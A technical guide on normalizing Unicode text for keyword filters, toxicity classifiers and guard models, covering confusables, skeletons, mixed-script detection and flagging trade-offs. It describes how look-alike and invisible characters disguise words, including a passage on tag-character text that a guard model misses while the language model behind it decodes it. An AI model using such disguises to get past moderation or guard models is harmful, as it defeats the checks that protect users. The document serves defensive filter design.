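Case folding is similar to lowercasing but is designed for comparing text. For instance, it turns the German ß into "ss" so that "Straße" matches "STRASSE". Unicode also defines NFKC_Casefold, a single operation that applies NFKC, folds case and removes default-ignorable characters. Ordinary case folding doesn't remove these characters, even after NFKC, so an operator should check which of the two a library offers.

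Folding case before replacing look-alikes can produce the wrong letter, because capitals that look alike can have small forms that don't. A Greek capital Ν looks like a Latin N, but its small form ν looks like a v. If someone writes "ACCOUNT" with a Greek Ν, folding gives "accouνt" and the look-alike table then turns it into "accouvt". Cyrillic Н has a similar problem.

Replacing look-alikes before folding case fixes letters such as Ν and Н but breaks others. The Unicode Consortium's list treats the capital I as a look-alike of the small l, and so also the Cyrillic capital І. Replacing first would therefore turn "Іnvoice" with a Cyrillic І into "lnvoice", while folding first gives a Cyrillic і, which the table correctly turns into i. The best solution is probably to replace capitals such as Ν and Н using a short table, then fold case, then replace everything else using a longer table.

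### The confusables list

The obvious source for a look-alike table is the Consortium's list of confusables, in a file called confusables.txt. It belongs to a standard known as UTS #39, whose current version, 18, is dated August 27, 2026. Hadley and Pournader (2026), in *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, describe how the list works. Each line maps a source character to a prototype, the character or characters that represent everything with that shape. The line for Cyrillic с reads

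0441 ; 0063 ; MA

where 0063 is the Latin c and MA is an obsolete field that remains for compatibility. A prototype can have more than one character. That of the ligature œ is o followed by e.

The list began with candidates from several sources, including programs that searched fonts for identical shapes and volunteers at Google, IBM and Microsoft. The people compiling it compared the candidates in common fonts, mainly those used in the menus and address bars of major operating systems, and removed pairs that always looked different at ordinary sizes. They then made the relation transitive, so that if X resembles Y and Y resembles Z, X and Z also count as look-alikes. This keeps the comparison simple but produces some odd pairs. The dotless Turkish ı counts as an i, for example, because the two look the same under an accent.

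The list's compilers concentrated on characters that are acceptable in identifiers. They did not prioritize styled letters, which matters little because NFKC converts most of them to plain letters. The list also doesn't equate á with a, since readers who know an alphabet usually notice its accents. That is reasonable for checking usernames but less so for filtering insults, which people still recognize when an accent is added.

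### The skeleton algorithm

The standard uses the list to compute a skeleton, a string that a program compares with other skeletons to find out whether two texts look alike. For ordinary left-to-right text, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Convert the text to NFD.
2. Remove the default-ignorable characters.
3. Replace each character with its prototype, if it has one.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

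If text includes right-to-left letters, the program first puts the characters in the order they appear on the screen and swaps brackets and similar signs for their mirror images where necessary.

For the disguised "account", the first step changes nothing, because a full-width ａ has no canonical decomposition. The second removes the zero-width space. The third turns the full-width ａ into a and the Cyrillic о into o, and the fourth changes nothing. The result is "account", which is also the skeleton of the ordinary word, so the two are confusable.

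Many skeletons look stranger than that. The list maps plain English characters too. The digit 1 and the capital I become a small l, the digit 0 becomes a capital O, and m becomes "rn":

| Text | Skeleton | Skeleton with case folded |
|---|---|---|
| account | account | account |
| acc0unt | accOunt | account |
| invoice | invoice | invoice |
| Invoice | lnvoice | lnvoice |
| modem | rnodern | rnodern |
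| modern | rnodern | rnodern |

This does no harm when a program only compares skeletons with each other. To use skeletons with a blocklist, the operator computes the skeleton of every listed word, and the program computes the skeleton of every word in a message and looks for matches. Both steps are necessary because a blocklist entry left as "modem" will never match its skeleton, "rnodern", so the filter will miss the word even when nobody has disguised it.

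Capitals cause a similar failure. "Invoice" at the start of a sentence has a different skeleton from "invoice", and folding case afterwards doesn't make them match. The operator can store the skeletons of each listed word in lowercase, with an initial capital and in all capitals. A chat server that uses skeletons to stop people from imitating nicknames folds case after computing the skeleton, because folding first would lose information about shapes. That order also catches "acc0unt", as the table shows.

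The last two rows show a false match. "Modem" and "modern" have the same skeleton because they can be hard to tell apart in small print. Ergo leaves out the rule for m to avoid such cases. An operator who keeps the rule should treat a match between skeletons as weaker evidence than a match with the listed spelling, and might send the message to a reviewer or a second filter instead of blocking it.

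Skeletons also change between Unicode versions. Hadley and Pournader compare them to hash codes, the short values that programs compute to look things up. A service that stores the skeletons of its blocklist has to recompute them whenever it updates its Unicode data. Otherwise, some listed words may stop matching without any error message.

### Why a skeleton is bad input for a classifier

A classifier scores a single string rather than comparing two, and it relies on what it learned from ordinary text. A skeleton is often not ordinary text. For example, the skeleton of "Remind me to pay him at 10" is "Rernind rne to pay hirn at lO". About one English letter in 40 is an m, so in most messages longer than a few words, the cleaning step would turn normally spelled words into ones that rarely or never appeared in the classifier's training text.

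Prototypes need not be Latin letters. Hadley and Pournader expect a skeleton to look like "a hodgepodge of different scripts", and say that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers". Their reason also applies to messages. The algorithm tests whether two strings look alike, so it only has to give both the same result, even an unreadable one, but normalization for a classifier has to produce the word the sender meant.

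The list's compilers therefore did not intend it for replacing look-alikes in the filter's copy. Replacement can still work, but only with a table that leaves ordinary letters and digits unchanged.

### Where the list and NFKC disagree

The list maps characters by appearance and NFKC by identity, so the two sometimes give different answers. For his software that checks usernames, the developer paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, compared their results for every character that the list maps to a single Latin letter or digit. The conflicts fall into a few groups:

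| Characters | Number | NFKC, with case folded | Confusables list |
|---|---|---|---|
| long s (ſ) | 1 | s | f |
| styled forms of capital I, including the Roman numeral Ⅰ | 16 | i | l |
| styled forms of the digit 0 | 7 | 0 | o |
| styled forms of the digit 1 | 7 | 1 | l |

NFKC and the look-alike table convert some characters differently, such as the long s (ſ), so the result depends on which step runs first. If NFKC runs first, "teſt" becomes "test" and the table's entry for ſ never applies. If the table runs first, "teſt" becomes "teft", and NFKC can't repair it because the long s is gone. A programmer could swap the two steps without noticing the error, since more common disguises would still be converted correctly.

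At first, paultendo described the 31 mappings as wrong for any system that normalizes its input. *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two* later corrected this. The standard's algorithm uses NFD, which leaves ſ (long s) unchanged, and the character does look more like an f. The mappings are therefore right for building skeletons, but wrong for recovering a word.

For a blocklist, NFKC and the skeleton can each miss a match that the other finds. In paultendo's example, the skeleton of "ſteve" is "fteve", so a check against existing usernames would miss "steve", while NFKC would produce "steve" and match. If a sender wrote "ſree" for "free", NFKC would produce "sree" and only the skeleton would match. Both comparisons are fast, so a keyword filter can make both and accept a match from either.

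Running NFKC first removes only part of the conflict. It turns a mathematical bold 1 into a plain 1, but the full list also maps a plain 1 to l, so a program that applied NFKC and then the full list would still change "account10" into "accountlO". Running NFKC first resolves the conflict for the long s, and folding case between the two steps resolves it for the capital I, but the digits stay correct only if the operator also removes their entries from the list.

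The Unicode Consortium's *Accumulated Feedback on PRI #540* (2026) includes a February 22 report that lists all 31 characters. The report accepts the mappings as correct visual judgments and asks the Consortium to document how the list interacts with NFKC. The standard's chapter on confusable detection still has no such guidance in version 18, so each developer has to work out the interaction.

Existing software normalizes text in different ways. According to paultendo's survey, the widely used Unicode library ICU follows the standard and uses NFD, as does the Chromium browser. The Rust compiler uses NFC, because mathematicians may want to use two styles of the letter pi in one program and NFKC would merge them. The Python library confusable_homoglyphs looks up each character without normalizing anything. Two libraries for detecting confusables may therefore give different results for the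 same message. Running the disguised "account" and "teſt" through a library is a quick way to check its behavior.

### From 6,565 entries to 613

To get a table that works after NFKC, paultendo wrote a script that filters the list. It keeps only entries that map one character to one Latin letter or digit, and drops those where NFKC already produces plain letters or digits:

| | Entries |
|---|---|
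| Full list | about 6,565 |
| No single Latin letter or digit as target | about 5,160 |
| NFKC already produces plain letters or digits | 766 |
| NFKC produces a different letter or digit | 31 |
| Left after filtering | 605 |
| Latin small capitals that paultendo added | 8 |
| Final table | 613 |

The script cut the table from 6,565 entries to 613, but NFKC accounts for only 797 of the removals. The script removed the rest because their targets were not single Latin letters or digits. That is no great loss for an English filter, but the operator of a filter that covers Russian or Chinese would have to build another table with different targets.

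These counts use Unicode 16.0 data. The current files, in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Data (Confusables and Identifiers)* (2026), are for version 18.0.0, for which the Consortium had planned significant revisions to the list. It has also approved more pairs of similar Chinese characters for a future version. An operator should therefore rerun the script rather than copy the old table. The result also depends on the Unicode version used by the program that runs the script, because a program with old data can't identify which newer characters NFKC would handle.

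The filtered table is safe to use only after NFKC. It has no entries for full-width letters such as ａ, so they will reach the filter unchanged if someone later removes the NFKC step. A program that doesn't use NFKC needs the unfiltered set of about 1,400 entries with Latin targets, including the 31 conflicts.

### Replacing the remaining look-alikes

Paultendo's software uses the table to reject usernames that contain a look-alike, without replacing any characters. A service can ask a person to choose another username, but it can't reasonably refuse every message that contains a Cyrillic letter, so a text filter has more reason to replace the characters and check the result. It should replace characters only in words that seem to be disguised Latin ones, or ordinary Russian will turn into a mixture of two alphabets.

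The program should separate letters from their accents with NFD before looking them up in the look-alike table. NFKC leaves the Cyrillic ё as one character, so a table that lists only the plain Cyrillic е will miss it. NFD splits ё into е and two dots, the table turns the е into a Latin e, and the final NFKC step joins the parts into a Latin ë. The standard's algorithm also starts with NFD.

While the accents are separate from their letters, the program can delete them, so that "áccount" becomes "account". Neither NFKC nor the confusables list does this. Deleting accents is worth considering for English, because accented vowels were common in both the tweets and the blackmail emails. But it also merges words that differ only in an accent, so it suits a blocklist better than text in French or Vietnamese.

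The operator should then add characters from the service's own traffic. The official list includes many that senders never use and lacks some that they do use, partly because readers accept looser resemblances in the middle of a sentence than in a web address. If a character stands for different letters in different messages, a fixed table can map it to only one, and the best choice is the letter it stands for most often in the operator's sample.

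A few automatic tests can check that the steps stay in the right order. The disguised "account" should come out as "account", "teſt" as "test", and "account10" with mathematical digits as "account10" with plain ones. Plain English should come out unchanged except for its capitals. Running the procedure twice should give the same result as running it once. The Consortium guarantees this for each normalization form, but not for a custom chain of steps.

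### Choices for a keyword list, a classifier and a guard model

The same procedure doesn't suit every filter:

| Step | Keyword list | Toxicity classifier | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFKC | yes | yes, after a paired test | in a second copy |
| Delete invisible characters | yes | yes | yes, and from the language model's input too |
| Fold case | yes | only if its training text had no capitals | no |
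| Replace look-alikes | yes | yes, with the filtered table | in a second copy |
| Compare skeletons | yes, as an additional check | no | no |

A keyword list benefits most from thorough normalization because it can't match variant spellings any other way, and it loses little because it doesn't use the style and capitalization that normalization removes. The operator has to normalize the listed words in the same way as the messages. Otherwise, an entry containing a capital letter or an accent that the procedure deletes can never match.

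A classifier works best on text that resembles its training data. If that data included capitals, folding case removes information, such as whether someone is shouting. Some tokenizers already apply NFKC, fold case or discard invisible characters, and repeating those steps gains nothing. NFKC also makes small changes to harmless messages, such as turning ™ into TM. These changes probably have little effect on the scores, but only a test on ordinary messages can confirm that. An operator who trains the classifier can avoid the mismatch by normalizing the training text the same way.

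An operator using a guard model also has to decide which text the language model behind it receives. Suppose the service deletes invisible characters from the guard's copy but sends the original to the language model. If a message is written entirely in tag characters, the guard sees an empty message, while the language model receives the full text and may be able to decode it, as several models did in the Reverse CAPTCHA tests. In this case, cleaning makes the service less safe than no cleaning at all. The service can close this gap by deleting tag characters before either model receives the message, except in the few flag emoji that need them.

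The other steps are less suitable for the language model's input because they can turn 2⁵ into 25 or replace letters in a Russian sentence with Latin look-alikes. The language model should therefore receive nearly the original text. The guard should also check that text, because the language model will act on it.

The guard can then check the normalized copy as well, and the service can act on the higher of the two scores. This catches requests that the guard recognizes in only one version, but it gives every harmless message two chances to be wrongly flagged. If the guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless originals and 2% of their copies, it will flag between 2% and 4% of harmless messages, depending on how often the two errors coincide. The operator may need a slightly higher threshold to compensate.

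The second check adds little computation if the service runs it only when the normalized copy differs from the original. If the guard's normalization keeps capital letters, it never changes plain ASCII English, so a service with mostly English traffic would check only a fraction of its messages twice.

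## What normalization misses or damages, and when to flag instead

Even carefully ordered normalization misses some disguised words and damages some ordinary text. Where either problem is likely, an operator can flag the message as suspicious instead of changing its text.

Standard normalization tools miss a lot. Cooper and colleagues ran four of them on the 700 offensive tweets and scored the output by its similarity to hand-restored text, where 1 is a perfect match. The untreated tweets scored 0.53. NFKD didn't change the score, and Unidecode raised it to 0.69. Across four hate-speech classifiers, the best F1 on text from any of the tools was 0.52, no better than on the untreated tweets, while the best on hand-restored text was 0.71. None of the tools used the confusables list, so a good look-alike table should do better, but that list also has gaps.

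### Look-alikes missing from the list

In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo searched for letters and digits missing from confusables.txt that resemble a to z or 0 to 9. A program drew each character and compared the images by structural similarity, a measure that is 1 for identical images. Of 23,317 candidates, 12,555 had a glyph in at least one of 230 Mac fonts, and 793 scored 0.7 or more against a Latin letter or digit. Nearly half of the 793 resembled l, i or j, because many scripts have a letter or digit that is just a vertical stroke.

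The real gap is smaller, partly because the program scaled all characters to the same size before comparing them. paultendo later found in *When shape similarity lies* that 154 of the 793 differed from their Latin look-alikes by more than a factor of two in width or height, which a reader would notice. Many of the others belong to ancient or rare scripts, such as Nabataean, that some devices can't display.

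The Unicode Consortium is slowly adding look-alikes. According to its *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, the new version includes part of a large backlog of public suggestions. In January 2026, a Consortium working group reported adding pairs that a contributor had suggested in 2018 and 2019. Most were in scripts such as Khmer, Sinhala and Thaana (the script of the Maldives), so they do little for an English filter.

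The list also covers only some of the letter combinations that look like a single character, such as "rn" for m. In *"oy" is ѹ*, paultendo counted 571,753 cases where two lowercase Latin letters resemble a single character in some font. Because each line of the list starts from a single character, it can't link two sequences that look alike. Hadley and Pournader give the example of the Tamil word *shri*, which people can type in two ways that look identical on some very common platforms.

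Operators can't wait for a complete list of look-alikes, but they can flag words that mix scripts, because Unicode assigns a script to every letter, listed or not. A Gothic letter in an English word is suspicious even if the table has no replacement for it. This check would still miss unlisted look-alikes within the Latin script, such as the medieval letter ꝱ for d.

### Resemblance depends on the font

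The Greek ρ and the Latin p look nearly identical in Verdana, with a similarity of 0.97, but score 0.49 in Courier New. In *Your font choice is a security decision*, paultendo counted the pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each of 74 Mac fonts. Arial had 239, Courier New 108 and Trebuchet MS 47. Whisper Security's *Whisper visual-confusables* (2026) compared the fonts that browsers use in the address bar on Android, Apple and Windows devices. Of the 2,402 pairs that looked alike on at least one of the three, 400 looked alike on all three.

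Paultendo suggests a smaller table for apps that control their own font. That makes sense for usernames, where the concern is one name passing for another. It is riskier for messages, because the operator of an email service doesn't know which font the recipient has, and people can read a disguised insult even when the odd letter is obvious. A pair that scores 0.49 may still work well enough for the sender, so a message filter should keep it in its table.

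### Characters with more than one reading

The Cyrillic letter Ӏ, used in Chechen and some other Caucasus languages, looks like both a capital I and a small l. A table that maps it to l will restore "biӀӀ" to "bill" but turn "ӀBAN" into "lBAN". Mapping it to I instead would fix "IBAN" but break "bill".

Digits can be worse, because misreading one changes an amount. The Bengali digit four, ৪, looks like an 8. An English reader will read "$৪00" as 800, but software that converts digits by numerical value will get 400. Hadley and Pournader describe a simple check that flags any string containing digits from more than one number system.

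A keyword filter can try every reading of an ambiguous character. A word with three such characters, each with two readings, has eight possible spellings to look up. Checking more spellings also means more accidental matches. A classifier usually needs a single version of the text, and a fixed table can't use the surrounding words to choose it.

### Words entirely in another script

The string "ѕсоре" looks like the English word "scope", but all five letters are Cyrillic, so a program that repairs only mixed-script words will not change it. About 7% of the disguised spellings that Cooper and colleagues collected were of this kind.

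A test that flags every word that could be read in another script catches "ѕсоре", but it also catches a lot of ordinary writing. The Russian word "сор" ("litter") looks like "cop", and "оса" ("wasp") looks like "oca". Davis and Suignard (2025), who edited the previous version of Hadley and Pournader's standard, warn that Latin and Cyrillic have so many look-alikes that such a test would flag many legitimate strings. Moderation API, a commercial filtering service, is too optimistic when it says in its documentation that genuine foreign words have no look-alike.

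The neighbouring words are the best evidence of whether a Cyrillic word is a disguised Latin one. Hadley and Pournader note that in web addresses, a Cyrillic imitation of "circle" is reasonable before the Cyrillic ending .рф but suspicious before .com. In a message, a filter should flag a Cyrillic word if every letter has a Latin look-alike, the Latin spelling is a listed word and the rest of the sentence is English. It should let the same word pass in a Russian sentence. For a one-word message, the account's usual language may help.

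Hadley and Pournader also suggest checking whether any single language's alphabet contains all the letters of a word. The Cyrillic "сігсӀе" would probably fail, since the і is used in Ukrainian and the Ӏ in Chechen. But "ѕсоре" would pass, because all of its letters are in the Macedonian alphabet.

### How cleaning damages ordinary text

| Cleaning step | Ordinary text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace look-alikes | Russian хорошо ("good") | xopoшo |
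| Replace look-alikes | Greek νόμος ("law") | vóμoς |
| Delete invisible characters | Persian for "a letter" | Persian for "names of" |
| Delete invisible characters | Sinhala for "Sri Lanka" | "Sri" has the wrong shape |
| Delete invisible characters | emoji of a woman astronaut | a woman and a rocket |
| Delete invisible characters | flags of England, Scotland and Wales | three identical black flags |

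The first result looks almost like Russian, but five of its six letters are now Latin. A Russian classifier would have as much trouble with it as an English classifier has with a disguised insult. Replacement can also create false matches, as when Cyrillic "сор" becomes Latin "cop".

Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, had a similar problem with its search engine. Someone had typed the Russian word for ozone, "Озон", with a Latin O, and searches for the correct spelling didn't find it. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Normalize homoglyphs in mixed-script tokens when possible* describes the fix, a program that looks only at mixed-script words. It tries to convert each word entirely to Latin and entirely to Cyrillic, and keeps a result only if it is all in one script. "Oзон" can't become Latin, because н has no common Latin twin, so the program keeps only the correct Cyrillic word. The search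 index stores it alongside the original in case the mixture was intentional.

A message filter could use the same method. It leaves ordinary Russian untouched and repairs words in either direction, Cyrillic to Latin or Latin to Cyrillic, which a table of Latin replacements can't do. But it handles only Cyrillic and Latin letters that match one to one. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Expand homoglyph normalization to more scripts (esp. Greek)* lists Greek as unfinished work and gives "fοοlprооf", with two Greek and two Cyrillic o's, as a word the current program isn't built for.

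The zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) stops two letters from connecting. In Persian, it can be the only difference between "a letter" and "names of". The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" also needs it. The zero-width joiner (U+200D) does the opposite. Without it, the first part of "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala takes a shape that Hadley and Pournader call unacceptable.

The Unicode standard has rules for keeping zero-width joiners and non-joiners only where they normally make a visible difference. A non-joiner may stay between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian, or within certain Indic consonant clusters. A joiner may stay only within such clusters. Latin letters never meet these conditions, so a program can safely delete both characters from the middle of an English word. The rules aren't perfect, since most of the sequences they allow in Tamil look the same with or without the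 joiner.

Emoji need an exception too, both for the joiners inside them and for the tags in three flags. The flag of Wales is a black flag followed by invisible tag characters that spell "gbwls" and a tag that marks the end. England and Scotland use the same black flag with different tags, so a program that deletes all tags makes the three flags identical. The program should keep tags in these three exact sequences and delete them everywhere else. If it kept whatever tags followed a black flag, a sender could hide a message in them.

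### When the filter and the recipient get different text

Damage from normalization is often tolerable if only the filter reads the normalized copy. A more serious problem occurs when the filter approves one version of a text and a person, a model or another program acts on a different one.

In 2013, Spotify's normalization of account names could give a different result when applied a second time. *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, by paultendo, describes how an attacker could register the name ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ, in small raised capitals, which became "BIGBIRD" after one pass and "bigbird" after two. A password reset for the attacker's account therefore applied to the real bigbird's account. The function had become inconsistent after an upgrade of the Python library it relied on.

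A filter can miss a problem if it checks a different version of a message from the one that is used. If a service checks the original text and cleans it afterwards, a keyword filter for "funding" will miss the word when a tag character separates "fun" and "ding", but the recipient will see "funding". Errors can also occur when the filter checks only a cleaned copy of a payment request, in which the look-alike table has turned ৪, the Bengali digit four, into 8. If the payment program reads the original digit as 4, it will pay an amount the filter didn't check.

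The remedy is to decide what each part of the system receives and to recheck any text that changes after the filter approves it.

| Part of the system | Text it should get |
|---|---|
| Checks for mixed scripts and invisible characters | the original, after decoding headers and HTML |
| Keyword list | the fully cleaned copy |
| Toxicity classifier | a cleaned copy that resembles its training text |
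| Language model | the original without unnecessary invisible characters |
| Guard model | exactly what the language model gets, and a cleaned copy |
| Human recipient | the original, or the same text as the language model |
| Moderator | the original with odd characters marked and the plain spelling beside it |
| Records for appeals and tests | the untouched original |

A service can remove unnecessary invisible characters before delivering a message without changing what readers see. Removing them also helps slightly, because some recipients will paste the message into an AI tool that can decode hidden text. Replacing look-alikes before delivery is riskier, because a wrong replacement would change what the sender wrote.

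Moderation API lets customers forward the cleaned text, mainly so that mobile carriers don't block it. The recipient then gets the same text that the other filters checked, including any mistakes made in cleaning. The company now stores the original characters and highlights suspicious words for moderators, showing each word's scripts, code points and plain spelling. It kept only the cleaned form of older messages, so it can't show what was odd about them.

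Keeping two versions of a word can cause trouble in later steps. When Wikimedia added its repaired spellings, they clashed with a step that splits words at apostrophes, and the search index for English Wikipedia could not be rebuilt. One test case was "Tolstoу's" with a Cyrillic у. With one possible fix, searches found the word but no longer highlighted it. An operator should test the whole chain of steps on such words, including the step that marks them for moderators.

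### How Unicode detects mixed scripts

To flag a word, a program only has to detect that its characters don't normally go together, without determining what the sender meant.

Hadley and Pournader's standard counts a string as mixed-script if no single script or writing system is shared by all its characters. Unicode's data list the scripts that use each character, and most letters have only one. Digits, punctuation and most accents can occur with any script, so they never make a string mixed-script. The standard then adds writing systems that combine scripts. A Chinese character, for instance, also counts as Japanese and Korean, and the two Japanese syllabaries, hiragana and katakana, both count as Japanese.

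| Text | What all characters share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Latin | single script |
| Circle with Cyrillic С, с and е | nothing | mixed |
| СігсӀе, all Cyrillic | Cyrillic | single script |
| Circ1e, with a digit | Latin | single script |
| Circle with mathematical letters after the C | Latin | single script |
| ねガ (hiragana and katakana) | Japanese | single script |

A mixed-script check misses mathematical letters and digits that stand in for letters, because both count as belonging to any script. NFKC converts the mathematical letters to ordinary ones, but the digits need a look-alike rule.

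The rules also change between versions. Version 18 treats Latin letters mixed with Chinese characters as one writing system, so the Chinese word T恤 ("T-shirt") is now single-script. The Japanese word Tシャツ, which means the same thing, still counts as mixed-script because it combines Latin with katakana.

The program should check each word separately, so that "Мой iPhone разрядился" ("My iPhone has run out of battery") passes even though it contains two scripts. But splitting text into words can hide a disguise. According to Wikimedia's *icu token repair*, the word splitter in the widely used ICU library always splits text where the script changes. It would cut "chocоlate" with a Cyrillic о into three pieces, each in one script, and a later check would find nothing wrong. A splitter that uses only spaces and punctuation avoids this.

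### Restriction levels

The standard also sorts strings into six levels, from the safest characters to no restrictions at all. It designed them for identifiers such as usernames, but they work for single words too:

| Level | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-only | basic English characters | account |
| 2. Single script | one script or writing system | áccount, ѕсоре, T恤 |
| 3. Highly restrictive | also Latin with Japanese, Korean or Chinese scripts | Tシャツ |
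| 4. Moderately restrictive | also Latin with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic and Greek | Latin with an Armenian letter |
| 5. Minimally restrictive | any mixture of scripts | Toys-Я-Us, аccount with a Cyrillic а |
| 6. Unrestricted | characters not recommended for identifiers | full-width ａccount, account with a zero-width space |

The level has to be calculated before cleaning, because NFKC would move the full-width word from level 6 to level 1. It also has to be calculated word by word, because identifiers can't contain spaces, so any message with more than one word would be at level 6.

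A rule that flags everything from level 5 upwards misses words that mix only Latin and Armenian, which are at level 4, and some of the blackmail emails used an Armenian letter for h. It also flags Persian words that need a non-joiner, because the standard no longer recommends joiners in identifiers. An English filter should therefore also flag Latin mixed with Armenian, and any filter should exempt joiners where the standard's rules allow them.

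### Ordinary words that mix scripts

Some words mix scripts for good reasons:

| Kind of writing | Example | Scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Tシャツ ("T-shirt") | Latin, katakana |
| Mathematics and science | Δt, kΩ | Greek, Latin |
| Brand and band names | Toys-Я-Us, KoЯn | Latin, Cyrillic |
| Bilingual writing | USB-кабель ("USB cable") | Latin, Cyrillic |
| Typing slips | Беларусi with a Latin i | Cyrillic, Latin |

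Normalization can also create mixed-script words. The micro sign in "5 µm" counts as belonging to any script, but NFKC turns it into a Greek μ, so "μm" then mixes Greek and Latin. This is another reason to check scripts on the original text.

Splitting words at hyphens avoids flagging "USB-кабель" and "Toys-Я-Us". A narrower rule handles several of the others. The manual that Debian, a version of Linux, distributes for the confusable_homoglyphs library describes flagging a mixed word only if the foreign letter could pass for a letter of the main script. This rule flags "Alloρ" because ρ looks like p, but not "AlloΓ", "KoЯn" or "kΩ". However, it again depends on the look-alike list, and a sender who writes Я for R will escape it.

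Typing errors are harder to exempt because they contain the same characters as a deliberate disguise. Wikimedia finds that look-alikes on its sites come more often from typing errors, missing keys and pasted text than from vandalism. For example, a Serbian keyboard makes it easier to type a Latin i than the Cyrillic і that Belarusian needs.

Wikimedia also measured how often its repair produced a new spelling in 10,000 random articles per language. It did so for 30 of about 3.2 million words in English and 1,064 of about 2.9 million in Russian, nearly 40 times the English rate. If a message has 20 words and the slips are spread evenly, about 0.02% of English messages and 0.7% of Russian ones would contain such a word. People edit encyclopedia articles more carefully than chat, so the real rates in chat may be higher.

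False alarms therefore mostly affect people who write in Cyrillic or Greek, switch between languages or need joiners to spell correctly. An average over a mostly English service can hide this. If 95% of messages are English and 5% are Russian, those rates give an overall false-alarm rate of only about 0.05%, but two-thirds of the wrongly flagged messages are Russian.

### What a flag is worth

The value of a flag depends on how rare disguise is. Suppose that a service handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 5,000 are disguised, and that a rule catches 95% of those, or 4,750. If it also flags 2% of the 995,000 ordinary messages, that adds 19,900 false alarms:

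precision = 4,750 / (4,750 + 19,900) = 0.19

So about four out of five flags are wrong, even though the rule catches nearly every disguise and is right about 98% of ordinary messages. This table compares other false-alarm rates, including the rough ones from Wikipedia:

| False-alarm rate | Ordinary messages flagged | All messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19,900 | 24,650 | 19% |
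| 0.7% (Russian articles) | about 7,000 | about 11,700 | 41% |
| 0.1% | 995 | 5,745 | 83% |
| 0.02% (English articles) | about 200 | about 4,950 | 96% |

Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would add only 250 correct flags and leave precision in the first row at 20%. Lowering the false-alarm rate improves precision far more. But if only 500 messages were disguised instead of 5,000, even the rule with 0.1% false alarms would have a precision of 32%.

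These figures count disguised messages, and not all of those are harmful. Some people write "lιмιтed edιтιon" because they like how it looks.

### Rejecting, reviewing or raising the score

**Rejection** needs the highest precision. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the service blocks about four ordinary messages for every disguised one, which would be hard to justify for insults in a chat. At 0.1%, it blocks about one ordinary message for every five disguised ones. That might be acceptable for bulk email, but many of the blocked senders will only have made a typo, and they may not be able to see it. The service should at least tell senders which word caused the rejection.

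Human review is easier on senders but takes time. At 30 seconds per message, reviewers would need about 205 hours for the rule with 2% false alarms and 48 hours for the one with 0.1%. If the service holds messages until someone reviews them, people who write in Russian will also wait longer than those who write in English. Review makes most sense for words that the cleaning step couldn't repair, since no filter can classify those properly.

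The third choice is to let the flag raise a risk score without deciding anything by itself. Suppose the classifier acts on scores above 0.80 and each flag adds 0.15. The flag then matters only for messages that already score between 0.65 and 0.80. If 1% of the wrongly flagged messages and 40% of the disguised ones are in that range (both figures are invented), the results are:

| Action on a flag | Ordinary messages affected, 2% rule | Ordinary messages affected, 0.1% rule | Disguised messages stopped |
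|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 19,900 | 995 | 4,750 |
| Review | 19,900 delayed | 995 delayed | up to 4,750 |
| Raise the score | 199 | about 10 | 1,900, plus those already above 0.80 |

Even the rule with 2% false alarms is useful in the last row, because about nine in ten of the additional actions are correct. The classifier has to score the cleaned copy, because the disguise would lower the original's score. The method does little for messages that cleaning can't repair, since their scores may stay too low for the addition to matter.

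For most multilingual services, raising the score seems the best default. Rejecting the input makes sense for a few narrow signals that have almost no innocent use, such as tag characters between Latin letters, although deleting the tags and filtering the result usually works as well.

An operator has to measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, because test sets of disguised names are too small and too one-sided. Paultendo's public benchmark has 120 malicious examples and only 20 harmless ones, so a rule with a 2% false-alarm rate has a 67% chance of flagging none of the harmless ones. The operator needs about 3,000 ordinary messages in each major language, with none flagged, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Moderation API has a "shadow" mode that records flags without acting on them, which is a sensible way to collect these figures.

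## Filters that can read disguised text

Cleaning and flagging leave the filter unchanged, so it still fails on any disguise that the cleaning step doesn't undo. An operator can also make the filter better at reading disguised text, mainly by training it on disguised messages, switching to a model that reads characters or bytes, drawing the text as an image and reading it back, or asking a language model to restore the normal spelling.

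### Training on disguised text

An operator with labelled messages can add disguised copies to the training data with the same labels. A classifier trained on the same scam message with "account" and with "аccount", where the first letter is Cyrillic, can learn to treat the two words alike. Harmless messages need disguised copies too, or the classifier may learn that Cyrillic letters are themselves a sign of abuse. The method adds no delay, because the classifier runs as before.

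Such training raised most of the classifiers in the Twitter study above an F1 of 0.85, though they had also learned how two annotators labelled one narrow sample. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019) ran a broader test in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, using about 64,000 Wikipedia comments and 860 tweets. They altered toxic words by scrambling letters, swapping in look-alike characters or substituting a similarly spelled word, then trained BERT on text altered in the same ways.

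The team also built a denoising model, which receives sentences full of altered words and learns to predict the original words from the remaining letters and the surrounding words. The surrounding words matter because "duck" can mean a bird or be a disguised swear word. A toxicity classifier then uses the denoising model's internal representation of each word.

| Model and test set | Recall, plain | Recall, altered | Recall, altered, after training | F1, plain | F1, altered | F1, altered, after training |
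|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Wikipedia | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Denoising model, Wikipedia | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| BERT, tweets | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Denoising model, tweets | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.63 |

Training recovered about half of the lost recall on the tweets but little more than a quarter on the Wikipedia comments. On the comments, F1 fell slightly even though recall rose, so the trained classifiers must have raised more false alarms. The denoising model did a little better than BERT on altered text before training, and the two were nearly equal after it.

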